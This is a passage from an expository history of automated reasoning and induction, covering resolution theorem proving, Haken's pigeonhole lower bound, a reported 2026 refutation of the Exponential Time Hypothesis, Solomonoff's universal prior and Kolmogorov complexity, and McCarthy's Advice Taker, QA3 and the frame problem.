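Lifting requires one addition to the rule. The clause P(x) ∨ P(y) has the instance P(a) ∨ P(a), which is just P(a), so two literals can become one. If resolution could cancel only one literal from each clause, then P(x) ∨ P(y) and ¬P(u) ∨ ¬P(v) would only ever produce clauses of two literals, and resolution would never find the contradiction between them. Robinson's rule therefore allows several literals in a clause to merge before they cancel. The first step of the algebra proof uses this to remove two literals of the associativity clause at once.

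### Searches that never end

A simple prover applies resolution in rounds, each time adding everything that it can derive in one step. It answers "yes" if the empty clause appears and "no" if a round adds nothing new. Completeness ensures that the program reaches every correct "yes". But the rounds may also continue for ever, as they do for two clauses about the natural numbers, where s(x) is the number after x:

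1. Number(0)
2. ¬Number(x) ∨ Number(s(x))

These clauses do not contradict each other, but resolution derives Number(s(0)), then Number(s(s(0))), without end. Robinson's purity principle settles this particular case. No literal outside clause 2 can cancel Number(s(x)), and Robinson proved that deleting a clause with such a literal does not affect whether the set is contradictory. Deleting clause 2 leaves only Number(0), so the set is not contradictory.

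No collection of such tests can settle every case, since Church and Turing had shown that first-order provability is only semi-decidable. Turing showed how to write, for any of his machines, a first-order statement that is provable if and only if the machine ever prints the digit 0. A procedure that decided provability would therefore also decide whether an arbitrary machine ever prints 0, which he proved no procedure can do.

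Setting a time limit does not help, because no computable formula gives the greatest number of steps that any theorem of a given length could require. If one existed, a prover could search for that many steps and safely answer "no" if it had found nothing. This would decide provability, which is impossible. Plaisted also concludes that there is no computable time bound on proving theorems.

### Pruning the search

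Even when a problem has a short proof, a prover can generate an overwhelming number of irrelevant clauses. Plaisted compares a resolution prover to "a prolific but not very well organized mathematician" who fills notebooks with trivial deductions. The first round on the grandparent problem produces five new clauses. One is that any parent of Ann is a grandparent of Bob, which is true but useless, since the problem mentions no parent of Ann. Researchers looked for ways to avoid such clauses without losing completeness.

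One of these was the set of support strategy, which Larry Wos, George Robinson and Dan Carson developed for a resolution prover they wrote at Argonne in 1964. Each step must use either the negated goal or a clause derived from it, so the prover never combines two premises with each other. This allows only one of the five clauses in the first round, clause 5 in the refutation above. The strategy is complete as long as the premises are consistent.

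Subsumption removes redundant clauses. A clause C subsumes a clause D if some substitution turns every literal of C into a literal of D. For example, ¬Parent(x, ann), "nobody is a parent of Ann", subsumes ¬Parent(bob, ann) ∨ Grandparent(bob, carl). Whenever the first is true, so is the second, so the program can delete the second. Robinson applied subsumption and the purity principle to the problem on which Gilmore's program had run for 21 minutes. Six deletions left two clauses that yield a contradiction in a single step.

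Ordering prevents a prover from reaching the same result by several routes. From A ∨ B, ¬A and ¬B, a program can reach the empty clause by cancelling A first or B first. If it ranks A above B and may cancel only the highest-ranked literal in each clause, it must cancel A first. For propositional clauses, any fixed ranking preserves completeness. If the clauses contain variables, the ranking must also remain consistent when terms replace those variables.

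Two strategies that are each complete can fail when combined. This happens with the same three clauses when ¬B is the negated goal and A ranks above B. Set of support forbids resolving A ∨ B with ¬A, because neither clause comes from the negated goal. Ordering forbids resolving A ∨ B with ¬B, because B is not the highest-ranked literal in A ∨ B. No other resolution is possible, so the prover stops without finding the contradiction.

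Resolution was still a large improvement. Plaisted recounts that, according to an early paper by Wos, it reduced the explosion in Davis and Putnam's method by a factor of more than 10⁵⁰. Plaisted adds that faster propositional methods and a different order of generating names might narrow that gap.

### Haken's theorem about pigeons

In propositional logic, the search for a resolution refutation always ends, but it may take a long time. If a set of clauses can be satisfied, a choice of truth values that makes them all true is short evidence of this, because anyone can check it quickly. In his Oxford lecture notes, James Worrell asks whether a resolution refutation can always be equally short evidence that a set is contradictory. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that some contradictory sets have no short resolution refutation.

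Haken's formulas are about putting n + 1 pigeons into n holes. Let p₁₂ mean that pigeon 1 is in hole 2, and so on. For three pigeons and two holes, the clauses are:

- Every pigeon has a hole: p₁₁ ∨ p₁₂, p₂₁ ∨ p₂₂, p₃₁ ∨ p₃₂.
- No two pigeons share hole 1: ¬p₁₁ ∨ ¬p₂₁, ¬p₁₁ ∨ ¬p₃₁, ¬p₂₁ ∨ ¬p₃₁.
- No two pigeons share hole 2: ¬p₁₂ ∨ ¬p₂₂, ¬p₁₂ ∨ ¬p₃₂, ¬p₂₂ ∨ ¬p₃₂.

The pigeonhole clauses, which say that every pigeon has a hole and no two pigeons share one, are contradictory when there are more pigeons than holes. Eleven pigeons and ten holes need only 561 clauses. But in *The intractability of resolution* (1985), Haken proved that the length of the shortest resolution refutation is not bounded by any polynomial in the length of the formula. Grigori Tseitin had shown in 1970 that a restricted form, regular resolution, can need exponentially long refutations. The general case remained open until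 Haken's paper, according to a review of it.

The number of steps grows exponentially with the number of holes, n, since every refutation has at least 2^(δn) steps for some fixed δ greater than zero, once n is large enough. Cook and Pitassi (1990), in *A Feasibly Constructive Lower Bound for Resolution Proofs*, call Haken's bound "superpolynomial" and credit later authors with exponential ones. The two descriptions are compatible because the number of clauses grows roughly as n³, so a bound that is exponential in n is somewhat less than exponential in the length of the formula. The later bounds, which are for other formulas, are exponential in the length as well.

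Paul Beame and Toniann Pitassi found a simpler proof, which the lecture notes *More Pigeons, and a Proof Complexity Lower Bound* present. It considers only arrangements in which each hole contains exactly one pigeon, with one pigeon left over. In these arrangements "pigeon 1 is not in hole 2" means that some other pigeon is there, so one can rewrite every clause without negations. Every refutation must then contain a wide clause, one that mentions at least a fixed fraction of all the pigeon–hole pairs. Suppose that a refutation is short. Some pair appears in a fixed share of its wide clauses. Putting that pigeon in that hole makes those clauses true, which removes them and leaves a refutation for one fewer pigeon and one fewer hole. Repeating this a few times removes every wide clause. But many pigeons and holes remain, so the remaining refutation must still contain a wide clause, which contradicts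 the assumption that the original refutation was short.

Haken also pointed out that the same formulas have refutations of polynomial length in extended resolution, a slightly stronger system that lets a proof introduce new letters as abbreviations for combinations of old ones. The new letters can describe a rearrangement that removes the last pigeon and moves any other pigeon in the last hole to the hole just freed. This leaves n pigeons in n − 1 holes. Repeating the rearrangement leads to two pigeons in one hole, which is an immediate contradiction.

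The bound also matters for SAT solvers, the programs that engineers use for large propositional problems. A solver tries truth values, and when it reaches a contradiction, it stores a new clause that rules out the combination that caused it. Plaisted describes this clause learning as essentially resolution. A solver that relies only on clause learning therefore needs exponentially many steps for the pigeonhole formulas.

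Short refutations can also be hard to find. In *Automating Resolution is NP-Hard*, Atserias and Müller proved that it is NP-hard to find a refutation at most polynomially longer than the shortest one. A fast general method for this would yield fast methods for every problem in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". Whether such methods exist is the P versus NP question.

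### The refuted Exponential Time Hypothesis

A well-known problem in NP is 3-SAT, which is to decide whether some choice of truth values makes every clause in a given set true, where each clause has three literals. With n variables there are 2ⁿ choices. Better algorithms reduced the base below 2, but the time still grew exponentially. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to which, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs 2^(cn) steps in the worst case.

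OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 that its AI had refuted the hypothesis. On the blog Computational Complexity, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Lance Fortnow gives the new bound for n variables and m clauses:

(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n log log n / √log n)

The first factor is only a polynomial. In the second, log log n / √log n slowly approaches zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for every positive c. The algorithm also counts the solutions, and it works for clauses of any fixed length. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains another refutation of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). An internal Claude model found that paper's core algorithm on 16 October without human input, in 14 million tokens of output. Both results have proofs in Lean, which checks every step by computer. In November Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page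 elementary proof, as John D. Cook reported in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

P versus NP is still open. To prove that P equals NP, an algorithm would have to solve 3-SAT in a polynomial number of steps, and the new bound is far larger. Fortnow also explains that the new bound gives no faster way to solve some other famous problems in NP, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities. Translating these into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the gain disappears.

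The result does not make provers faster in practice either. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination of truth values unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. The algorithm is therefore an exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

Haken's theorem does not depend on the hypothesis, because it concerns the length of resolution refutations. An algorithm for 3-SAT need not produce a resolution refutation. For some families of formulas with clauses of fixed length, every resolution refutation is exponentially long in the number of variables. On sufficiently large formulas in such families, the new algorithm would take fewer steps than the shortest refutation has lines.

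## 1960–1978: Solomonoff's universal prior

McCarthy's story of the computer in the old house gave no way to choose among the many programs that print the same beginning of a sequence. In his report of November 1960, Solomonoff counted all of them but gave the shorter ones more weight. He was then working for the Zator Company, a small research firm in Cambridge, Massachusetts, funded mainly by the military. Gács and Vitányi write that the report went to every Air Force contractor with even a vague interest in the subject. They suggest that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, whose courses Solomonoff had attended in Chicago, may have inspired the idea of basing probabilities purely on logic.

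Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, held that almost all inductive problems, and perhaps all of them, can be stated as the task of assigning probabilities to the possible continuations of a sequence of symbols. To tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, for example, one can write down descriptions of known mushrooms, each followed by 1 for edible or 0 for poisonous, and end with the description of a new mushroom. Predicting the next symbol then amounts to predicting whether the new mushroom is edible.

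### Random bits on the input tape

The usual definition of the universal prior today comes from a later, tidier version by the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin. It uses a universal machine with three tapes: an input tape read in one direction only, an output tape written in one direction without erasing, and a work tape.

Suppose that whenever this machine needs another input bit, someone tosses a fair coin and enters 1 for heads or 0 for tails. Most of the resulting input does nothing interesting, but occasionally the tosses produce a working program. The universal prior of a string x, written M(x), is the probability that the machine's output begins with x.

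The coin spells out a particular program of 10 bits with probability 2⁻¹⁰, or 1/1,024, and a program p of length |p| with probability 2^(−|p|). To get M(x), we add up these probabilities for all programs whose output begins with x. Some care is necessary to avoid counting the same tosses twice. If the machine has already printed x by the end of a program p, then p followed by any further bits also produces x. The sum therefore includes only minimal programs, which no longer produce x if we remove their last bit:

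M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x

The probability that the next bit is 1 is then M(x1) / M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1. Predicting this way is called Solomonoff induction.

No minimal program for x is the beginning of another, so any series of tosses can begin with at most one of them, and the sum cannot exceed 1. This is a case of Kraft's inequality, which Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, illustrates with the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111. None of them begins another, and their probabilities add up to 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1. Solomonoff's 1960 report did not have this restriction. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, so if each has a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, the weights for every length add up to 1 and the sum over all lengths is infinite. Solomonoff made the sum finite by multiplying the weights by a factor that shrinks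 as the strings get longer.

The preference for short programs follows from treating all input tapes alike. Rathmanner and Hutter start from programs of one fixed length, all equally likely. If that length is 100 bits, a 10-bit program that reads no more input is the beginning of 2⁹⁰ of them, while a 20-bit program is the beginning of only 2⁸⁰. The shorter program therefore gets 1,024 times as much weight. Rathmanner and Hutter consider this a fundamental justification of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations. However, the argument assumes a particular machine, and which programs are short depends on that machine.

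### Ten zeros

Suppose that the data so far are ten zeros, and that only two programs fit them. One prints zeros for ever and takes 3 bits. The other prints ten zeros and then ones, and takes 9 bits because it has to specify where the change comes. Their weights are 2⁻³ = 64/512 and 2⁻⁹ = 1/512, so the odds are 64 to 1 in favour of "all zeros". For the two strings involved:

- M(ten zeros) = 64/512 + 1/512 = 65/512
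- M(eleven zeros) = 64/512

The probability that the next bit is zero is 64/65, or about 98.5%. Both programs fit the data perfectly, so the 64-to-1 preference comes entirely from the prior. "Ten zeros, then ones" resembles Goodman's "grue", and here it gets less weight because its program is longer.

If the eleventh bit is another zero, the second program is ruled out. The next zero would then be certain if there were only two programs, but the full sum over all programs always includes others that predict a change, such as "eleven zeros, then ones". The weight of such a program depends on how briefly it can specify when the change comes. For a long run of identical symbols, Rathmanner and Hutter give the probability of a change after n of them as 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor, where K(n) is the length of the shortest program for the number n. A change is therefore more probable after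 1,000,000 identical symbols than after 982,093, because a million has a shorter description, though both probabilities are tiny. Rathmanner and Hutter defend this odd-looking result on the ground that simple numbers are more likely to mark a real change in a world with so much structure.

### What Solomonoff had proved by 1964

Solomonoff published the theory in 1964 as a two-part journal article. The first part presents four models of induction, including a Bayesian model with a prior based on the lengths of programs. Solomonoff had strong but informal arguments that three of the four were equivalent, and was unsure about the remaining one. He investigated the accuracy of the predictions informally, and wrote in the abstract that "few rigorous results are presented".

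According to Gács and Vitányi, Solomonoff proved that the length of the shortest description hardly depends on the choice of machine. The second of his 1964 papers applies the theory to tosses of a biased coin and to sentences from a probabilistic grammar, with calculations but no rigorous results. The papers therefore contained no theorem that the method would predict well. Solomonoff published such a theorem in 1978, using a result that Levin had proved in the meantime.

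### Kolmogorov complexity and the choice of machine

The lengths of 3 and 9 bits in the example are specific to one universal machine. Another could be designed on which "ten zeros, then ones" takes 3 bits and "all zeros" takes 9. That machine would give another zero a probability of only 1/65, or about 1.5%.

The invariance theorem limits how far two machines can disagree. Let U be a universal machine of the following kind: for every machine T there is a finite string r, an interpreter for T, such that U prints the same output from r followed by p as T prints from p alone. Any program for T then becomes a program for U when we put r in front of it. If K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x, it follows for every string x that:

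- K(x) on U is at most K(x) on T plus |r|.
- M(x) on U is at least 2^(−|r|) times M(x) on T.

The length of the interpreter depends on the two machines but not on x. If T is universal in the same sense, there is also an interpreter in the other direction, so the complexity of any string differs between the two machines by at most a fixed number of bits. With interpreters of 1,000 bits each way, a string that takes a million bits on one machine takes between 999,000 and 1,001,000 on the other. The theorem doesn't help with a string of ten zeros, because a possible difference of 1,000 bits is far larger than the 6 bits that separate the two programs. Critics of the prior have stressed this freedom to choose the machine. In *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* (2008), Solomonoff proposed that researchers use it to build what they already know into the machine, by giving short codes to concepts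 they expect to be useful.

K(x) is now called Kolmogorov complexity, after the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov. He discovered it independently in 1963 and 1964, and a third inventor, Gregory Chaitin, followed soon afterwards. As Bédard explains, Solomonoff was interested in induction, Kolmogorov in information and Chaitin in randomness. Solomonoff had the idea first, but he used it only as a step towards his prior, and his papers received little attention until Kolmogorov began citing them in 1968.

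No program can compute K(x) for every x. Bédard introduces the difficulty with Berry's paradox, in which the phrase "the smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less" describes that number in nineteen syllables. The proof replaces descriptions with programs. If some program could compute K, a slightly longer one could go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. But that program would be much shorter than a million bits, which contradicts the string's having a complexity above a million bits.

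The universal prior sums contributions from many programs, but the length of the shortest one roughly determines the result. If the shortest program whose output begins with x has k bits, it contributes 2^(−k) to the sum, so M(x) is at least 2^(−k). Gács and Vitányi also give an upper bound of about k² times that value. For k = 1,000, the bounds differ by a factor of a million, or about 20 bits out of 1,000. The two conclude that predicting from the shortest explanation is not too different from predicting from all of them.

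### A mixture of all semicomputable hypotheses

The programs described so far each print one fixed sequence, but the universal prior also covers probabilistic hypotheses, such as "this coin comes up heads 60% of the time". Suppose the input begins with an r-bit program that tells the machine to copy all further input bits to its output. For an n-bit string x, this program followed by x contributes 2^(−r) × 2^(−n) to M(x). The first factor is the weight of the fair-coin hypothesis, and the second is the probability that a fair coin produces x. Other programs turn the random input into tosses of a biased coin, or into a random walk.

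One can therefore define the prior in a second way, as a weighted average over probabilistic hypotheses. If ν(x) is the probability that a sequence begins with x according to the hypothesis ν, then the mixture is:

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(x), over all lower semicomputable semimeasures ν

This is the P(D) of Bayes' rule, with 2^(−K(ν)) as the prior of each hypothesis. K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for ν. The list of hypotheses has a forbidding name, but both parts of it have simple meanings:

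- **Semimeasure.** In an ordinary probability distribution, the probabilities of x0 and x1 add up to the probability of x. In a semimeasure they may add up to less, and the empty string may have a value below 1. The missing probability covers the case in which nothing follows x. M is a semimeasure because some programs print x and then stop, or go on computing for ever without printing anything more.
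- **Lower semicomputable.** Some program prints a rising series of numbers that approaches ν(x) from below, but nothing in the series shows how close it has come.

These conditions admit more than the computable distributions because no program can list exactly those distributions, since it cannot determine in general whether a given piece of code defines one. A program can, however, list the lower semicomputable semimeasures by going through all programs and ignoring any increase in a value that would make the probabilities of x0 and x1 add up to more than the probability of x. The list contains every computable distribution, along with some hypotheses that leave part of the probability unassigned.

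The two definitions, M and ξ, agree up to a constant factor. Solomonoff had tentatively suggested something similar in 1964, a combination of all computable ways of assigning probabilities to the next symbol. Levin supplied the theorem that made it work, in a 1970 article with Alexander Zvonkin. He proved that M is itself a lower semicomputable semimeasure and that it dominates all the others. This means that for every hypothesis ν on the list and every string x:

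M(x) ≥ c × 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(x)

Here c is a constant that depends only on the machine. The inequality follows from the mixture form, because the right-hand side is one term of a sum with no negative terms. For each hypothesis, M gives the data at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the hypothesis gives them, however long the data become. Vitányi explains in *A General System for Machine Learning* that the universal prior can therefore replace any computable prior and give almost the same predictions.

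Levin wanted a framework for studying randomness and was not responding to Solomonoff, whose work he had heard about from Kolmogorov and found hard to digest. Solomonoff welcomed the new version but disliked the missing probability. He preferred to rescale the predictions to add up to 1, dividing M(x1) by M(x0) + M(x1) instead of by M(x). He argued about this with Levin and the logician Robert Solovay for years. Around 1992, Solovay proved that any such rescaling changes some relative probabilities by more than any constant factor. Solomonoff later proved that, with his own method and data from a computable source, the expected size of these changes quickly falls to zero.

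### The convergence theorem of 1978

Solomonoff's theorem applies when the data come from a computable probability distribution μ that the predictor does not know. Each bit may be random, and its probability may depend on all earlier bits. If K is the complexity of μ, the total expected squared error of the predictions is at most about K ln 2 / 2, however long the sequence. Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* (2000) gives the full proof, which uses the rescaled version of M and takes five steps. The steps below leave out the constant c, which contributes only a fixed amount.

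1. By dominance, M(x) is at least 2^(−K) × μ(x). Dividing and taking logarithms gives ln(μ(x) / M(x)) ≤ K ln 2 for every string x.
2. Since this holds for every string, it also holds on average. Averaging over all strings of length n, with the probabilities that μ gives them, yields a quantity called the relative entropy of μ and M, which is therefore at most K ln 2.
3. The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities of its bits, each given the bits before it. The logarithm turns this product into a sum. By this chain rule, the relative entropy for n bits is the sum of the expected relative entropies of the n single predictions.
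4. Suppose that the next bit is 1 with true probability a, and the prediction is b. By Pinsker's inequality, 2(a − b)² ≤ a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)), where the right-hand side is the relative entropy for that one bit. For a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, the left side is 0.32 and the right side about 0.37.
5. Adding up over all n predictions, twice the total expected squared error is at most K ln 2, so the error itself is at most K ln 2 / 2.

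For a source of 100 bits, the bound is 34.7. (Rathmanner and Hutter's version is twice as large because they add the errors for both possible symbols.) A prediction that is off by 0.1 has a squared error of 0.01, so the expected number of predictions off by 0.1 or more is at most about 3,470, even over an endless sequence. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so if the expected squared error of the nth prediction falls smoothly, it has to fall faster than 1/n.

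Gács and Vitányi illustrate the range of the theorem with a sequence in which every second bit is a binary digit of π and the others are random. The predictions approach 1/2 for the random bits and certainty for the digits of π, even though neither the alternating structure nor π is programmed into the predictor.

The theorem limits the total error but not when it occurs. A source may print zeros for a million steps and then switch to something complicated. The bound still holds because a program for the source must also describe the later behaviour, which makes K large. Solomonoff gives the example of a system that has become good at answering algebra questions and is then given linguistics questions. A source that can answer both has a much longer description, so the theorem allows many new errors.

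A later bound on future errors depends on the complexity of the source given the data already seen. Rathmanner and Hutter describe a sequence that repeats one complicated image of about a million bits. Before the first copy, the bound allows hundreds of thousands of errors. After it, the bound is small, because a program that already has the image only needs to copy it.

Small errors in the probabilities could still produce infinitely many extra wrong guesses. If a predictor that knew μ had an error probability of 1/n² at step n and Solomonoff's had 1/n, the squared differences would have a finite sum, but the first would be expected to make finitely many errors and the second infinitely many. Hutter proved that this cannot happen with predictors that guess 0 or 1 at random, using their own probabilities for the next bit. If the predictor that knows μ makes E errors on average, Solomonoff's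 makes fewer than H + √(2EH) more, where H is about K ln 2. For a 100-bit source and E = 1,000,000, that is about 11,800 extra errors, or 1.2%. If that source is deterministic, E is zero, and Solomonoff's predictor is expected to make fewer than about 70 errors on the whole infinite sequence.

These guarantees are strong for such a weak assumption, but they require a computable source, and K is usually unknown. They also concern M itself, which no computer can calculate, so practical learning methods have to use computable substitutes.

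### Counterparts in deduction and induction

Rathmanner and Hutter extend their comparison of priors with axioms into a full table of correspondences:

| | Deduction | Induction |
|---|---|---|
| Type of inference | specialisation or derivation | generalisation or prediction |
| Framework | axioms of logic | axioms of probability |
| Assumptions | non-logical axioms | prior |
| Inference rule | modus ponens | Bayes' rule |
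| Results | theorems | posterior |
| Universal scheme | Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory | Solomonoff's probability |
| Universal inference | universal theorem prover | universal induction |

Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory is a short list of axioms in which mathematicians can express practically all of mathematics. Solomonoff's prior is similarly broad because it gives some weight to every computable hypothesis. Resolution can serve as the universal theorem prover. The last row does not show that a program can get closer to the ideal in deduction than in induction.

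Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, worked out how uncomputable Solomonoff induction is. A program can approach M(x) from below by running all possible programs in parallel and adding 2^(−|p|) each time a minimal program p has printed x. The total never falls, so once it passes 1/1,000, M(x) must be greater than 1/1,000. While the total is below 1/1,000, another program may still print x later. Whether M(x) is greater than 1/1,000 is therefore semi-decidable, as is whether a first-order statement is a theorem.

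Predictions are harder to approximate, because each is a ratio of two such totals. Suppose the totals so far are 0.010 for M(x1) and 0.020 for M(x), so the estimated probability of a 1 is 50%. If a 7-bit program that prints x0 is then found, it adds 1/128 to M(x) only, which lowers the estimate to 36%. A 6-bit program that prints x1 then adds 1/64 to both totals and raises the estimate to 59%. The estimates converge to the right value, but they are neither lower nor upper bounds on it, and no general test shows when they are close. Leike and Hutter call such a quantity limit computable and prove that the predictions are not lower semicomputable.

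| Question | What a program can do |
|---|---|
| Are these propositional clauses contradictory? | Always settle the question |
| Does this first-order statement follow from the premises? | Confirm every "yes", but perhaps run for ever on a "no" |
| Is M(x) greater than 1/1,000? | Confirm every "yes", but perhaps run for ever on a "no" |
| Is the probability that the next bit is 1 greater than 1/2? | Keep revising its answer until it is right, with no sign of when that has happened |

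Rescaling the predictions to add up to 1 does not change their level of computability. Excluding programs that print only finitely many symbols makes the prior harder to compute, because that requires determining which programs print forever. Leike and Hutter proved that on some universal machines the resulting prior is not even limit computable.

No algorithm can compute M exactly, because M is dominant. Suppose a program could compute M, and therefore its predictions. A second program could then print 0 whenever the prediction gives 1 a probability above 1/2, and print 1 otherwise. M would give each bit of this sequence a probability of at most 1/2, and the first t bits together at most 2^(−t), which shrinks towards zero. But the sequence is computable, so one of the hypotheses in the mixture gives it probability 1, and by dominance M must always give it more than some fixed positive amount,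 which is a contradiction. The same construction gives, for any computable predictor, a computable sequence on which the predictor never gives the correct next bit a probability above 1/2.

### How much information theorems and data contain

Kolmogorov complexity also gives a precise meaning to the old remark that a deductive conclusion is already contained in its premises. A program that contains a theory's axioms and a general prover can print every theorem the prover derives. The prover has the same length for every theory, so the complete, infinite list of theorems has a program only slightly longer than the axioms and contains almost no information beyond them. Specifying a single theorem may take more bits than specifying the whole list, because its place in the list must also be given.

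Almost every series of coin tosses keeps adding nearly one bit of information per toss. There are 2ⁿ possible results of n tosses but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one result in 1,024 can be printed by a program that short. In contrast, a short program can print the endless digits of π, so observing more of them adds almost nothing for someone who already has that program.

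This measure of information does not account for running time. The program that lists the theorems may take longer than the age of the universe to reach an interesting one, and a person who sees the theorem's proof learns something useful even though the axioms already implied it.

Chaitin proved that the limited information in a theory also restricts what it can prove about complexity. For any given formal language, there is a fixed number c such that a consistent theory with true axioms that takes N bits to write down cannot prove of any particular string that its complexity exceeds N + c. If it could, a program could search the theory's theorems for the first such proof and print the string in question. That program would need only the N bits of the axioms and a fixed number of bits for the search, so for a large enough c it would be shorter than N + c bits, and the theorem would be false.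 Strings of such complexity are easy to produce by tossing a coin. After N + c + 21 tosses, the probability that the result has a program of N + c bits or fewer is below one in a million, but without further axioms the theory cannot prove that the string has no such program.

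## 1958–1996: logic as a way to store knowledge of the world

In November 1958, at a symposium in Teddington near London, John McCarthy proposed the Advice Taker, a program that people could improve just by telling it facts. Programmers usually give a computer a sequence of orders, and they need to know a program well before they can change it. In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy (1960) proposed giving the machine mostly statements about its situation and its goal, written in a logical language, and letting it deduce what to do. The order of the statements would matter little, and the machine could combine each new one with those it already had. McCarthy's ultimate aim was a machine that learned from experience as well as people do, but he started with one that people could tell things to, because he argued that a program can learn something only if someone could also tell it that thing.

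### Deducing a trip to the airport

McCarthy's example is a man at his desk who wants to get to the airport. The machine's premises include:

- At(I, desk), At(desk, home), At(car, home), At(home, county), At(airport, county)
- At(x, y) ∧ At(y, z) → At(x, z)
- Walkable(home), Drivable(county)
- A rule for walking: if two things are in the same walkable place and I am at one of them, I can walk to the other
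- Want(At(I, airport))

A similar rule for driving adds the condition that you are in the car. The remaining premises state that going to a place puts you there, that one action can follow another, and that the machine should begin any plan that leads to its goal. From all the premises, the machine deduces Do(go(desk, car, walking)), and deducing a statement of this form makes it act.

McCarthy used general rules instead of assuming outright that one can drive from home to the airport. Listing such facts separately would take 4,950 statements for a county with 100 known places, one for each pair, and nobody has memorised them all.

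The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who spoke after McCarthy, said the paper belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". He objected that the conclusion did not follow, since a taxi might be cheaper and the example ignored the time of the flight. He also asked how a machine with millions of facts would pick out the few it needed. McCarthy replied that the logic was meant to be faultless, although nobody could guarantee the premises. He expected that solving the conceptual difficulties in a small example would make it easy to add more detail. This proved too optimistic, and both of Bar-Hillel's objections came up again in the following decades.

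McCarthy had not yet written the program, but he and Minsky reported at the time that he was developing a programming language for it. That language became Lisp.

### Answers and plans from QA3

Cordell Green of the Stanford Research Institute built a working system of this kind, QA3, in Lisp. It stored facts as clauses and answered questions by resolution, which looks for a contradiction between the facts and the denial of what one wants to prove. An ordinary refutation shows only that an answer exists. Green, in *Theorem-Proving by Resolution as a Basis for Question-Answering Systems*, added a marker to the denial that records what the variables turn into. For the question "Is there an animal?", the proof runs:

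1. ¬Animal(y) ∨ Answer(y). The denial, with the marker.
2. ¬Man(x) ∨ Animal(x). Every man is an animal.
3. ¬Man(x) ∨ Answer(x). From 1 and 2.
4. Man(smith). Smith is a man.
5. Answer(smith). From 3 and 4.

Resolution ignores the marker, so line 5 corresponds to the empty clause, and QA3 replies "YES, y = Smith". If QA3 has stored only that Smith or Jones is at work, it names both as alternatives. If it can prove neither a statement nor its negation, it replies "Insufficient information" when both searches have ended, which means the facts do not settle the question. It replies "No proof found" when time or memory ran out, in which case a longer search might have succeeded.

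The same method produces plans if each statement includes the situation in which it holds. Green (1969), in *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving*, gives the example of an object o that is at place b in situation s₁. A robot can push it from b to c and from c to d:

- At(o, b, s₁)
- At(o, b, s) → At(o, c, push(o, b, c, s))
- At(o, c, s) → At(o, d, push(o, c, d, s))

Here push(o, b, c, s) is the situation that results from pushing o from b to c in situation s. The question is whether o is at d in any situation. The proof works backward from d, filling in the marker step by step until it contains push(o, c, d, push(o, b, c, s₁)). Read from the inside out, this is a plan to push the object from b to c, then from c to d.

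QA3 also solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with three discs, which takes seven moves. It generated 98 clauses and kept 25, of which the proof needed 13. But this run used a good set of axioms. Several people wrote axioms for the puzzle, and many of their versions led to no solution. Green warned that four discs could be much harder. The user had to state the problem both correctly and in a form that suited the search.

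### The frame problem

Suppose that blocks A, B and C stand on a table, that A is red, and that a robot moves A onto B. If move(x, y, s) is the situation after block x moves onto y, the effect of the action is On(x, y, move(x, y, s)). A program can deduce that A is now on B. It cannot deduce that A is still red or that C is still on the table, since its premises do not rule out that the move changed these things too. It needs two more axioms:

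- Colour(z, c, s) → Colour(z, c, move(x, y, s)). Moving a block changes no colours.
- On(z, w, s) ∧ z ≠ x → On(z, w, move(x, y, s)). Every block except x stays on whatever it was on.

If the robot can also paint blocks, it needs two similar axioms for painting. Adding a property such as temperature requires another axiom for every action that doesn't change it. M actions and N properties need almost M × N of these "frame axioms", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*. With 100 actions and 50 properties, that is nearly 5,000 axioms stating which properties an action doesn't change.

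McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named this the frame problem in 1969. They had tried to prove that a person can look up a telephone number and then make the call, but they could not show that the person still had a telephone after looking up the number. Frame axioms also make proofs longer. As Green pointed out, a prover must establish every condition it needs in every situation along the way, so after ten moves it takes ten steps to show that A is still red. The axioms may also be false, because moving a block into a pot of paint changes its colour.

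### The Lighthill report

In 1973 Britain's Science Research Council published a survey of artificial intelligence by the applied mathematician James Lighthill, who blamed many of the field's disappointments on the "combinatorial explosion" in such searches. As a store of knowledge grows, the number of ways to combine its items grows far faster. Lighthill thought that programs had succeeded mainly where people had supplied detailed knowledge of a narrow subject. British funding for the field fell sharply afterwards.

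Researchers already knew about the combinatorial explosion, since McCarthy had worried about long searches at Dartmouth in 1956. But it was a serious objection to the Advice Taker, because each new fact that was supposed to make the program more capable also gave its prover more to combine.

### Conclusions that new facts can overturn

A faster prover would not have been enough, because ordinary deduction is monotonic, meaning that new premises never invalidate an earlier conclusion. From "all birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird", it follows that Tweety flies. If we then add that Tweety is a penguin and that penguins do not fly, the old proof is still valid, so the program can now derive a contradiction, from which every statement follows.

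One can weaken the rule to cover only normal birds, with Ab(x) for "x is abnormal":

Bird(x) ∧ ¬Ab(x) → Flies(x)

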